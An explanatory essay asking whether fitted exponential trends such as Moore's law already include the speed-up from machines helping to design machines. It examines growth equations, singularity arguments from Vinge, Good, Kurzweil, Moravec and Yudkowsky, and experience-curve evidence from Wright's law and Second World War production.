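# Do exponential trends already account for accelerating technological progress?

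## What does it mean to say that technological progress is accelerating?

Technological progress is improvement in what machines and methods can do, or in how cheaply they do it. Forecasters usually track it with a single number, such as the count of transistors on a chip or the price of a unit of solar power. For many technologies, that number has changed by a roughly constant percentage each year for decades, and people who see the resulting curve tend to describe progress as accelerating. "Accelerating" has two meanings, and much confusion about the future of technology comes from switching between them.

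"Accelerating" can mean that each year brings a larger absolute gain than the year before. Savings at a fixed interest rate accelerate in this sense, because the account earns more every year. Growth by a constant percentage per unit of time is exponential, and its doubling time (the time the quantity takes to double) stays fixed. "Accelerating" can also mean that the percentage rate itself rises, so that doubling times shorten. This is superexponential growth, and savings would grow this way if the bank raised the interest rate whenever the balance went up.

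The table shows two quantities that start at 1 and take two years to first double. The steady one keeps doubling every two years. For the quickening one, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last: 2 years, then 1.8, then 1.62, and so on.

| Year | Steady quantity | Its growth over the past two years | Quickening quantity | Its growth over the past two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
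| 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 100% | 4.3 | 117% |
| 6 | 8 | 100% | 10.4 | 141% |
| 8 | 16 | 100% | 28.8 | 176% |
| 10 | 32 | 100% | 95.6 | 232% |

The steady quantity gains 1, then 2, 4, 8 and 16, so it accelerates only in the weaker sense that its gains get larger. At year four, the two quantities are still within 10% of each other. By year ten, the one with the rising growth rate is three times as large as the steady one.

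The difference is visible on a logarithmic scale, where equal vertical distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 2 is as tall as the step from 16 to 32. The steady quantity doubles every two years, so it appears as a straight line whose slope depends only on the doubling time. Each doubling of the other quantity takes less time than the one before, which makes its line curve upward.

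### One equation for both meanings

A short equation covers both kinds of growth, and slower kinds too:

ds/dt = k·s^p

Here s is the level of the technology, ds/dt is the speed at which that level rises, and k is a positive constant that sets the timescale. The exponent p determines how strongly the present level affects the speed of further improvement. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) uses the equation to sort models of runaway progress, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) also starts from it, each with different letters. Dividing both sides by s gives the percentage rate of growth, k·s^(p−1). The type of growth depends on whether that rate falls, stays constant or rises as s increases.

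- **p below 1:** the percentage rate falls and doubling times lengthen. With p = 0 the growth is a straight line on ordinary graph paper, and with p = ½ it eventually follows the square of time. For any p between 0 and 1 the absolute gains still increase, so even growth slower than exponential "accelerates" in the weaker meaning.
- **p equal to 1:** the rate is k at every size. The solution is s = s₀·e^(kt), where s₀ is the starting level, and the doubling time is about 0.69/k.
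- **p above 1:** the rate rises with size, and each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. Those shrinking intervals add up to a finite total, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on adds up to 2. The quantity therefore reaches infinity at a definite date, t* = s₀^(1−p) / ((p−1)·k). This is hyperbolic growth.

The quickening column in the table has p of about 1.15. It passes 39,000 in year 16, and because its doubling times sum to 20 years, it has no finite value at year 20. A hyperbola has no moment when it takes off, even if its last stretch looks sudden. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) makes this point for p = 2 by plotting the growth rate, which climbs gradually over the whole range.

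One can use the model without believing that growth will become infinite. Sandberg describes economists who ruled out p above 1 because infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, which left the exponential as the only acceptable case. Sandberg objects that a highly simplified model does not have to hold forever, and that a hyperbola can fit present and near-future growth well until some neglected factor takes over. This seems right, and it applies to exponentials too, since they also run into limits. Ord notes that economists call exponential growth a "knife-edge" solution of this equation because it requires p to be exactly 1. So a forecaster who assumes a constant percentage rate is making a fairly specific assumption, even if it feels cautious.

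Some forms of superexponential growth never reach infinity. Ord's example is ds/dt = s·log(s), where the percentage growth rate, log(s), rises without limit, but s grows as an exponential of an exponential and remains finite at every date. Ord also considers feedback that works in rounds, where a laboratory must finish one AI system before that system can help build the next. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and finitely many finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. Growth can still be superexponential under those conditions, so evidence that growth is faster than exponential does not establish that it will become infinite by a certain year.

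### Moore's law and two ways to forecast

The best-known exponential in technology is Moore's law, the observed exponential growth of transistors per chip. It began with very little data. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five points from the years 1959 to 1964. Each point gave the number of components per circuit at which the cost per component was lowest, and the number was doubling about once a year. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, extended the line by ten years and arrived at 65,000 components by 1975. (Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so the line started from a circuit with about 64.)

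This was a trend forecast. Moore fitted a curve to past values and extended it, with no model of what drove them. He did check that the endpoint was possible, working out that 65,000 components would fit on about a quarter of a square inch at dimensions the industry could already manage, and that heat would not rule them out. But these checks don't explain why the number should double every year rather than every three. For the longer term, he justified the rate by saying there was "no reason to believe it will not remain nearly constant".

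Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, began to explain the growth. He traced it to several sources, including larger chips and finer lines. Line widths had shrunk from about 25 micrometres in 1961 to 5 in 1975, which alone fits about 25 times as many components into the same area if the gaps between lines shrink in proportion. Moore also credited "circuit and device cleverness". With newer data, he slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

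Breaking growth down in this way is a step towards a causal model, which derives progress from inputs such as researchers, computing power and existing knowledge. The difference between a causal model and a trend line matters most when an input changes. If the chip industry had lost half its engineers in 1970, the 1965 line would still have ended at 65,000, because it depends only on the date. A causal model would have given a lower figure, though quite possibly a wrong one, because its builder would have had to estimate how much engineers matter.

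The equation above can serve in either role. A forecaster may choose k and p because they fit the record, or may argue for a value of p from how a technology's progress affects the speed of its further progress, an effect called feedback. Moore's law shows that the two roles can be hard to distinguish in practice. Chip companies adopted the doubling as a target, and the Computer History Museum calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy. The line may have stayed straight partly because thousands of engineers were trying to keep it straight, and their efforts don't help us forecast a technology for which nobody has set such a target.

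### The singularity, in several senses

Much of the argument about acceleration has used the word "singularity". In mathematics, the word can mean a point at which a quantity becomes infinite, as the hyperbola does at t*. Writers on technology use it more loosely. Sandberg counted nine meanings and found few if any writers who thought infinite progress plausible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, grouped the main meanings into three schools in an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He separated a modest core claim from a strong one for each school.

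Yudkowsky calls one school Accelerating Change and associates it with Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose "law of accelerating returns" extends Moore's law to technology in general. Its core claim is that technological change keeps speeding up because new technology helps create more technology, so people are wrong to expect only about as much change in the future as they have seen in their own lives. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given invention, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

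The Event Horizon school follows Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) observed that computer hardware had followed "an amazingly steady curve". Largely on that basis, he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that progress would go much faster once such minds drove it, and that people would reach a point "where our models must be discarded". He therefore extrapolated the hardware trend only up to the arrival of such minds. He also argued that if they never arrived, the hardware curves would level off because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work needed to sustain them. On this view, even keeping an exponential trend going requires some automation of design.

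In Yudkowsky's summary, the school's core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, just as a person couldn't know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing as well as Deep Blue. The chess example supports this claim less than it seems to, because a weak player who can't foresee the moves can still predict quite reliably who will win.

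The Intelligence Explosion school goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why this process would repeat. If humans could build the machine, and it is a better designer than they are, then it can build a machine better than itself, and so can each successor. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

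If intelligence can be compared across systems and each machine does what it is capable of, the reasoning establishes at most a sequence of ever better machines. It doesn't establish when they would arrive or how large each improvement would be. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep getting better forever, but the total gain would never exceed twice the first improvement. The strong claim in Yudkowsky's essay adds an assumption borrowed from nuclear physics, that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. According to this claim, progress then surges to minds vastly more powerful than human ones before physical limits stop it.

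Chalmers distinguishes this from a "speed explosion", an argument he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that machines of human ability take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series finishes within four years. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, which is the case p = 2 in the equation. A doubling still requires two years' worth of thinking, but more thinking fits into each calendar year, and this turns exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. Chalmers adds that physics would stop the series well short of infinity, although he sees little reason to think human brains are near the physical limits.

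Yudkowsky observes that the schools' core claims support one another: technology feeds on itself, intelligence is the source of technology, and minds above the human level would change the world beyond recognition. The strong claims, however, tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the computers of 2099 is predicting the work of those minds, which is impossible under the strong Event Horizon claim. The same person is also assuming that progress will keep its old pace, whereas under the strong Intelligence Explosion claim it would move from the speed of neurons to that of transistors and far exceed the earlier trend.

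Some people argue that a curve fitted to decades of progress already includes the effect of using better tools to make tools, so any progress that thinking machines add will continue the same curve. Others reply that humans did the research behind that curve, so it cannot show how fast progress will be once machines do the research.

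## Why might a fitted growth curve already include the acceleration?

Engineers lay out, simulate and check each new chip on computers that contain earlier chips. The argument that a fitted curve already includes this feedback goes like this:

1. Engineers already use computers to design computers.
2. They were doing so during the years that produced the curve, so whatever speed this added is part of the growth rate that a forecaster measures.
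3. Extending the curve at that growth rate carries the feedback forward, along with everything else that drove progress.
4. A forecaster who extends the curve and then adds a further speed-up, because machines will design better machines, is counting one effect twice. The idea of a coming singularity predicts nothing that the curve doesn't already predict.

The feedback has been getting stronger all along, which makes the argument harder to dismiss. In the 1960s people drew circuits largely by hand, and software has since taken over more and more of the design work. If giving machines more of the work were enough to raise the growth rate, the line for transistor counts should have curved upwards on a logarithmic scale. If anything, it became less steep, since Moore's one-year doubling had become a two-year doubling by 1975. Something offset the extra automation, and it might offset the next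 round too.

### Tyler's case that the explosion has already begun

Tim Tyler, an essayist on machine intelligence, has argued this at the greatest length. In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tyler objects to Good's starting point, a machine that surpasses every human at everything. Tyler argues that an explosion needs only an intelligent system that can modify itself, and that people and their machines already form one. Tyler even counts the keyboard and mouse as brain-computer interfaces. Programmers once spent much of their time fitting machine code into tiny memories. Compilers now do that work, and other tools reorganise code without changing what it does.

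Networks of people and machines design today's machines, and both the machines and the networks are improving. This also answers the objection that the explosion can't have started because individual humans aren't getting any cleverer. In a talk on companies, Tyler describes firms as self-improving systems that can use automation to replace, a bit at a time, the one component that is hard to upgrade, the human brain. In another talk, on the speed of a "take-off", Tyler asks when to start measuring. If Google built the first machine to take off, should we count from the company's founding, some fifteen years of self-improvement earlier?

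Tyler doubts that progress would jump when the last slow human leaves the process. By then automated programmers would be writing most of the code, so progress would already be fast, and people would keep reviewing the results for a while, less and less often as their confidence grew. *The Singularity is Nonsense*, also by Tyler, adds that an exponential looks the same at every point, so it has no date at which it takes off. That is true of exponentials, but it doesn't establish whether growth will stay exponential, which is the matter in dispute.

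Tyler ends the talk on take-off by saying that we "probably will see extremely rapid progress", and calls the prospect alarming. But Tyler rejects the idea of a break between the present process and a future one.

The link to extrapolation came out most directly in a 2013 online discussion of a new report by Yudkowsky. Tyler complained that Yudkowsky had treated the engineers behind Moore's law as a fixed quantity, when only their brains were fixed and their culture, machines and software were all improving. Another participant took this to mean that engineers were already using faster computers to build faster computers, so the cycle was "cooked in to the extrapolation" and there was no reason to expect progress to exceed it. Tyler called this a correct summary.

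### Why feedback might produce only a steady exponential

Tyler's argument does little to explain why growing feedback would leave the growth rate unchanged. *The Curve of Capability* (2010), by a writer using the name rwallace, offers a mechanism. Each generation of computers helps design the next, but designing each generation in a given time takes about twice the computing power needed for the last. Because the computers doing the work are also twice as fast, each design takes as long as the one before, and the doubling time stays fixed even with the full effect of feedback included.

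In Chalmers's speed explosion, every doubling took the same two years' worth of thinking, so each took half as long on the calendar as the one before. rwallace's case differs only in how fast the design work grows. If the work grew by a factor of 1.8 per generation while speed still doubled, each generation would take 10% less time than the last, as in the quickening column of the earlier table. At a factor of 2.2, each generation would take 10% longer, and growth would be slower than exponential. So rwallace needs the factor to be very close to 2, but offers no measurement of it. The straightness of Moore's law is evidence that the forces on chip design roughly balanced over that period, but it doesn't explain why they did.

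The post tries to support the figure with a general rule that each doubling of resources brings roughly the same gain in capability. In the late 1980s, rwallace added half a megabyte of memory to a home computer, and some twenty years later added 2,048 megabytes to another. The second upgrade was about four thousand times larger, yet the benefit felt the same because each had doubled the machine's memory. Chess programs gain a roughly constant number of rating points from each doubling of computing power. Go programs began to do the same once programmers found a search method that could use the extra power.

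By 2018, computer chess ratings had risen in nearly a straight line for over thirty years, while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. That year Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton's technology-policy centre, CITP, asked what would happen if designing machines were like chess, so that a machine's performance as a designer rose only with the logarithm of its intelligence. Intelligence would then grow like T·log(T), where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible in machine design, though he says nobody can know for sure.

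This is a good answer to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It is less helpful to Tyler and rwallace, because it shows that a system can improve itself and still grow much more slowly than an exponential, so feedback alone doesn't determine the shape of the curve.

Human evolution is an awkward case for rwallace's rule. Over five or six million years, human ancestors roughly tripled their brain size and went from a small niche to mastery of the world. rwallace argued that apes were already highly developed in perception, movement and social reasoning and lacked only the ability to handle symbols, so gaining it had an outsized effect. Computers could make a similar jump only if researchers had long neglected some key ability, and rwallace saw no such neglect. This explanation may be right about apes, but it implies that a system can jump ahead of the usual curve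 when it gains a missing component. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion could say that the missing component in chip design is a machine that does the engineers' thinking.

Readers of the post raised a version of this objection. A process with several necessary steps can't go faster than its slowest one, and they argued that the slowest step in chip design was still human thought. Suppose a design takes a year of computation and a year of human work. Doubling the speed of the computers cuts the total from 24 months to 18, and infinitely fast computers would cut it only to 12. As long as people do the other half, there is a limit to how much faster computers can speed up the design of later ones, and that limit was already in place when the past curve was recorded.

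In reply, rwallace agreed that bottlenecks exist but said they always will. If the human bottleneck is removed, something else will limit progress, such as data from the physical world. Engineers have always been free to work on whichever obstacle was easiest to remove, so the historical growth rate already reflects one bottleneck replacing another. I think reasoning alone is unlikely to settle this.

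### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil, too, holds that past growth already contains the feedback, and wrote down equations for it. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, works with two quantities. V is the power of computing, in calculations per second for a fixed cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. An appendix to one of his later books, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), gives the derivation more cleanly:

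- Computing power is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁·W.
- Knowledge accumulates at a speed proportional to computing power: dW/dt = c₂·V.
- Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂·W.

This is the p = 1 case of the equation in the previous section, with k = c₁c₂. Knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially, and Kurzweil calls the result a "regular Moore's Law". Feedback drives all of the growth in this model, but the doubling time stays constant.

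The trouble was that Kurzweil's data didn't fit it. He plotted 49 calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century by their speed per $1,000, and even on a logarithmic scale the points curved upwards. Speed for a given cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001. (Other writers dispute that the long record of technology has this shape.)

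To get a rising growth rate, Kurzweil added a third quantity, N, the resources society spends on computation, and assumed that it also grows exponentially, with N = c₃·e^(c₄t). Knowledge then accumulates in proportion to computing power multiplied by spending, so dW/dt = c₂·N·V = c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t)·W. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is therefore c₁c₂c₃·e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. It is superexponential but stays finite at every date, like Ord's example of s·log(s).

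Kurzweil also fitted a double exponential directly to the data. It implies doubling times of about 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000, close to the ones he reports. His equations show how a growth rate could rise, but they don't account for the size of the rise in this fit. In the equations the growth rate is proportional to spending, so the fit's 3.4-fold rise in the growth rate over a century would mean that spending on computation also rose only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000. It must have risen far more, since Kurzweil's appendix puts it at about a trillion dollars a year by 2005.

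So people who say that the existing curve already covers the acceleration may have different curves in mind. rwallace means a steady exponential, while Kurzweil means a curve whose growth rate, in his view, has been rising for a century and will keep rising. If both curves start from Kurzweil's fitted value for 2000, his formula gives a value for 2049 more than 30,000 times higher than a constant doubling time of 1.2 years does.

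### What the extended curve takes for granted

In Kurzweil's equation, spending growth depends only on time, not on knowledge or computing power. Sandberg found it unclear why this should be so, since a more knowledgeable economy would presumably have more to spend. Kurzweil's verbal explanation includes the feedback that his equation leaves out. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he says that "as we improve the price performance, we put more resources into that technology".

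If we put that sentence into the equation by making spending rise in proportion to knowledge, dW/dt becomes proportional to W² and growth becomes hyperbolic. Sandberg says that any positive feedback of this kind would lead to infinity at a finite date, which is slightly too strong. Spending that rose with any positive power of knowledge would have that result, but spending that rose only with the logarithm of knowledge would give Kurzweil's double exponential again. Kurzweil considers the hyperbolic case in the appendix and rejects it, partly because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and partly because the trends so far match a double exponential. Sandberg's objection that a simple model doesn't have to hold forever applies to the first reason.

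The other inputs also matter, especially human effort. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. Under this assumption, people working at a steady pace produce an ordinary Moore's law without help from computers. When Moravec also let computers contribute to research in proportion to their speed, computer speed reached infinity at a finite date.

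Suppose that in this model human work alone would double computer speed every two years. Fourteen years before the end, computers do less than 1% of the research, and the doubling time is within a week of two years. Three years before the end, they do about a third of the research, and speed doubles in about 15 months. The early data already include the feedback, but a forecaster who fitted an exponential to them would miss nearly all of its later effect.

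Moravec thought the multiplying assumption "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. But weaker versions still produced a curve that reached infinity, and the curve was exponential only when computer speed was proportional to knowledge. Kurzweil starts from that proportional assumption and calls it conservative.

A similar dispute has come up over AI forecasts. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company, which develops the Claude models, is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems, and that this is speeding up its work. Some people object that adding this speedup to the existing trend counts it twice. The usual answer is that AI's help was too small to show up in the data for most of the period the trend covers. Even if engineers write code three times as fast, research speeds up by less than that if they have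 to wait for experiments to run.

Tyler touched on a similar difficulty in the talk on take-off. J. Storrs Hall, a critic of fast take-off, had argued that the first AI able to do computer science would only add one more scientist to the field. Tyler replied that such an AI might have a greater effect than one human because it could be cloned. But cloning researchers would change how fast the research workforce grows, and this wasn't possible in the decades that produced Moore's law.

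The numbered argument therefore holds only if the feedback stays as strong, relative to the growing difficulty of the work, as it was when the data were recorded, and if the other inputs, such as researchers and money, keep growing as they did then. Its defenders usually leave this premise unstated.

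## Can different causes produce the same growth curve?

Studying the fitted curve more closely can't show whether feedback will keep matching the difficulty of the work. The curve records how fast chips improved while people designed them. Several different causes could have produced this curve, and their effects may differ once conditions change. Hypotheses about these causes are observationally equivalent, meaning they fit all the available data equally well but make different predictions about untested conditions.

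Yudkowsky (2008) replies to a commenter named Tyler in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly an AI could improve itself. Tyler had repeatedly argued in the comments that chip engineers already use computers, so Moore's law already includes that feedback. Yudkowsky answers that engineers who use computers are in a very different position from engineers who run on them.

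### Calendar time and thinking time

The post takes Moore's law as a doubling of computer speed every eighteen months. (One reader objected that the law is about transistor counts. Yudkowsky replied that he was using the name for the whole family of exponential hardware trends.) Two hypotheses fit that record:

- Computers improve exponentially in calendar time. Yudkowsky counts this time in orbits of Mars around the Sun, which makes it plain how odd the calendar would be as a cause.
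- Computers improve exponentially in the time that researchers spend thinking, experimenting and building.

Human brains have always run at the same speed, so each researcher has always had one year of thinking time per calendar year. Any chart of past progress therefore supports two hypotheses equally: that progress depends on calendar time, and that it depends on researchers' thinking time. Yudkowsky prefers the second because we already know that chips come from engineers' work, not from the passage of time. The two hypotheses make different predictions only if researchers start to think faster.

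So he imagines that they do. The researchers are now "uploads", human minds running as software on the chips that their own factories produce. The rest of the economy runs on the same chips, and robots speed up to match. Let s be the speed of computers relative to today's, t the calendar time and y the thinking time that has passed for the researchers. Measure both times in units that make Moore's law simply s = e^t. The derivation is short:

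1. If progress depends on thinking time, then s = e^y. As long as brains run at a constant speed, y equals t and this is the ordinary Moore's law.
2. Uploads on a computer of speed s get through s units of thinking in one unit of calendar time, so dy/dt = s.
3. Putting the two together gives dy/dt = e^y.
4. Rearranging to e^(−y) dy = dt and integrating gives y = −ln(C − t), where C is a constant. If y is zero when t is zero, C is 1.
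5. Computer speed is then s = e^y = 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches C.

Differentiating the last line gives ds/dt = s², which is the growth equation with p = 2. Its solution is the same curve as Chalmers's speed explosion. The table shows how many calendar months pass before computers complete each doubling, if a doubling always takes eighteen months of thinking.

| Doublings completed | Human researchers | Uploads who get new chips after each doubling | Uploads who get new chips continuously |
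|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 36 | 27 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 54 | 31.5 | 22.7 |
| 4 | 72 | 33.8 | 24.3 |
| Infinitely many | never | 36 | 26.0 |

Yudkowsky's prose describes the version with steps, where the doublings take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on, adding up to 36 months. His equation describes the continuous version, where the researchers benefit from every small improvement immediately. In that version, the end date is one unit of time away, where a unit is the thinking time in which speed grows by a factor of e, or 18/ln 2 ≈ 26 months.

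These dates aren't forecasts. Yudkowsky says known physics rules out infinite computation in finite time, and that the scenario is not "the tiniest bit realistic". The scenario also leaves out what he considers the interesting part of an intelligence explosion, since the uploads are faster than people but no smarter.

The method is the useful part, and it also works for research that doesn't progress exponentially. If R(y) is the speed of computers after y units of thinking, the equation becomes dy/dt = R(y). If human engineers would have made no improvement in chips from 2020 to 2030, uploads would also be stuck for ten years of thinking, but at 64 times human speed, that would take them about eight weeks.

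The result depends a good deal on the shape of R. If chip speed rises linearly with thinking time, running the researchers on the chips makes its growth exponential. If it rises with the square of thinking time, which is far slower than Moore's law, the uploads' speed still becomes infinite at a finite date. If it rises only with the logarithm of thinking time, the equation is the one behind Felten's example, and chips improve hardly any faster than they did with human designers.

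### How strong was the feedback already?

Although engineers in 2008 were not uploads, they did use computers in their work, so Tyler could point to some feedback. Yudkowsky borrowed a way to measure it from personal finance. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and buys a single $10,000 bond paying $500 a year has used earnings to raise earnings, but only once, and will make $100,500 a year from then on. Someone who starts with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest has capital that grows by 4% every year. The test for telling the two kinds of investor apart is to give them an extra $10,000 and see whether their future income rises.

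The same test for chips would change only the engineers' computers. Suppose Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use them but not learn from how they were built. Yudkowsky guessed that "not all that much" would happen in either case, and that the doubling time would be seventeen or nineteen months instead of eighteen. Uploads who received chips from six doublings ahead would work 64 times as fast.

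Yudkowsky invited anyone from Intel to correct him. Jed, a former Intel employee who had spent two years in process engineering, replied that the relationship between computing power and progress was "probably" close to linear, with a multiplier that "is not small". A chip can run only as fast as its slowest signal paths allow. Engineers find those paths with physical simulations, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Yudkowsky had argued that Intel could make up for old computers by linking many of them together. Jed answered that few people could write software that ran well on many processors, and that such software was much harder to change.

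Yudkowsky then asked for a rough figure, and Jed estimated that computers from ten years ahead would make a design cycle hundreds of times faster. But the number of transistors that fit on a chip depends on the manufacturing process, which takes a lot of physical experiment to improve. Jed cautiously assumed that extra computing power wouldn't speed up that improvement at all. On that assumption, Yudkowsky's guess might be about right for transistor counts, at least when the engineers get better computers, though it is far too low for design. Jed thought that with much worse computers, new designs would appear much more slowly and very large ones would be impossible to manage.

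Jed also mentioned that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex, because the extra complexity used up the extra computing power. In *The Curve of Capability*, rwallace assumed a similar balance without measuring it. Jed's account suggests that the feedback in chip design was strong and that the growing difficulty of the work cancelled it out, though one person's recollection isn't a measurement either. Another reader found this suspicious because chip makers were moving from faster processors to more processors at the time, and parallel software would have had to improve at exactly the right pace for Moore's law to continue unchanged.

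Tyler objected instead that Yudkowsky had done "the wrong sum". Intel's chips might do little for productivity inside Intel, but they help people all over the world write software tools, design monitors and put useful information online, all of which Intel's engineers then use. A proper test would take ten years of progress away from everybody's computers. This seems right, and the effect would surely be larger than a month.

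Tyler added that without such self-improvement, technology wouldn't advance steadily at all. That doesn't follow, since the people in Moravec's model produce exponential growth without help from computers. A straight line on a logarithmic scale could therefore result from strong feedback cancelled by rising difficulty or from no feedback, so the curve couldn't settle even Tyler and Yudkowsky's disagreement about the past.

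Hanson objected to the theory. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the post with comments by both men. Hanson points out that factors can encourage one another in a loop without making growth accelerate, and that Yudkowsky's model omits things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Earlier in the debate he gave the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built computer tools to help them build better tools. The team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse but never became radically productive, even at improving their tools, and Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s. Hanson thinks this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

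Yudkowsky largely accepted the point about loops. He said most self-improving AIs wouldn't take off, and a loop can get stuck for a very long time if its output stops rising. On his account, Engelbart's tools were like a low-coupon bond, because they didn't speed up the team enough to produce the next round of improvements. Hanson asked where the line falls between a small effect and a tremendous one in any realistic model, but didn't get an answer in that exchange.

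Yudkowsky's guess about Intel looks weak, because Jed gave good reasons to think that chip design depended heavily on current computers, and Tyler showed that the test was too narrow. But the argument about calendar time and thinking time doesn't depend on that guess. However much computers had helped, the people using them still thought at the speed of human brains, so the record contains no case in which that speed changed. The semiconductor workforce had also grown enormously, as another reader noted. Neither of Yudkowsky's hypotheses includes the number of researchers, so more than two explanations fit the curve.

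The size of the acceleration is much less certain because it depends heavily on Yudkowsky's assumption that robots speed up along with the researchers, as Jed's remark about physical experiments shows. Suppose that 4.5 of the eighteen months behind each doubling go on laboratory and factory work that nobody can speed up. If the uploads get new chips after each doubling, the first doubling takes 18 months, the second about 11 and the third about 8, but none takes less than 4.5. Progress approaches four times its original speed, which would be a dramatic break from the trend, but the curve no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. Yudkowsky allows for this by saying that if physical work is the bottleneck, the equation should use the speed of sensors and robots instead.

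### Wright's law and Moore's law

Forecasters of technology costs face the same ambiguity, and in their case history has supplied something close to the missing experiment.

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright published a study of aircraft production costs. Wright's law, which generalises its findings, holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the number of units made so far. In this literature, "Moore's law" means that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. If production stopped, cost would stop falling under Wright's law but continue to fall under Moore's law, where it depends only on the date.

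If production grows exponentially, nobody can tell Wright's law from Moore's law using the cost data. Under Wright's law, the logarithm of cost equals a constant minus w·log(Z), where Z is cumulative production and w measures how strongly cost responds to it. If Z grows exponentially at rate r, log(Z) rises by r every year, so the logarithm of cost falls by w·r every year, as in Moore's law. Sahal pointed this out in 1979.

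Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, checked the relationship on 51 products, from chemicals and beer to hard drives. They estimated w, r and the annual rate of decline separately for each product, and found that the three numbers were related as Sahal had said. The price of solar panels, for example, fell by about 11% a year over four decades while cumulative production grew by about 37% a year, doubling every 2.2 years. The same decline can also be described as a 23% fall in price with each doubling of cumulative production.

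A product's output often jumps around from year to year, but its cumulative production grows more smoothly, because one unusual year changes the total of all years so far only a little. Lafond and colleagues derived a formula for this smoothing. If output grows by about 10% a year on average, the growth rate of cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as the growth rate of output. Cumulative production therefore looks exponential even when output doesn't, and plotting cost against it gives nearly the same fit as plotting cost against the date.

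The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters when someone wants to change how much the world produces. Suppose governments bought enough solar panels to double r. If Moore's law gives the true cause, the purchases would make no difference, and panels would cost about 30% of today's price after ten years. They would cost about 9% if Wright's law gives the true cause. If production stopped altogether, the price would still fall to about 30% under Moore's law but would not fall at all under Wright's. Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law more convenient for business-as-usual forecasts, but say that Wright's law can inform policy, provided that experience does lower costs.

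A correlation between cost and cumulative production can't establish that experience lowers costs, because lower prices also increase sales. The economist William Nordhaus showed this in 2014 with a model in which cost falls through both experience and the passage of time, and demand responds to price. Suppose that experience has no effect. Costs fall by 5% a year for outside reasons, demand would grow by 5% a year even at constant prices, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by another 1%. Production then grows by about 10% a year, and an analyst who plots cost against cumulative production will find a 29% fall in cost with each doubling, even though experience contributed nothing. If a government paid for extra production because of that figure, costs would fall no faster.

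### Separating the two with wartime production

To measure how production affects cost, one needs output to change for reasons unrelated to cost, and preferably to fall as well as rise. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) recognised in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* that American arms production in the Second World War came close to this. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and battlefield needs largely determined what the factories made. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that the criterion was "not low costs but victory". Output of many products then levelled off or collapsed before the war ended.

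When output collapses, cumulative output nearly stops growing while time keeps passing. If the cost stops falling too, experience was probably responsible for the earlier decline, but if it keeps falling at the old rate, something else was. Ford's production of the M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and was much lower by the next spring, yet the labour needed for each car kept falling throughout. That counts against the current rate of output as the explanation. It doesn't decide between experience and time, because both were still increasing. To separate them, the three researchers needed many products with different histories.

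They assembled three sets of data:

- 152 monthly series on the hours of labour needed per unit, covering aircraft, ships and, from Ford's own archives, mostly motor vehicles.
- Costs of 523 military products at two dates, one early and one late in the war. These came from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives.
- Monthly indices of the prices in War Department contracts from January 1942 to August 1945.

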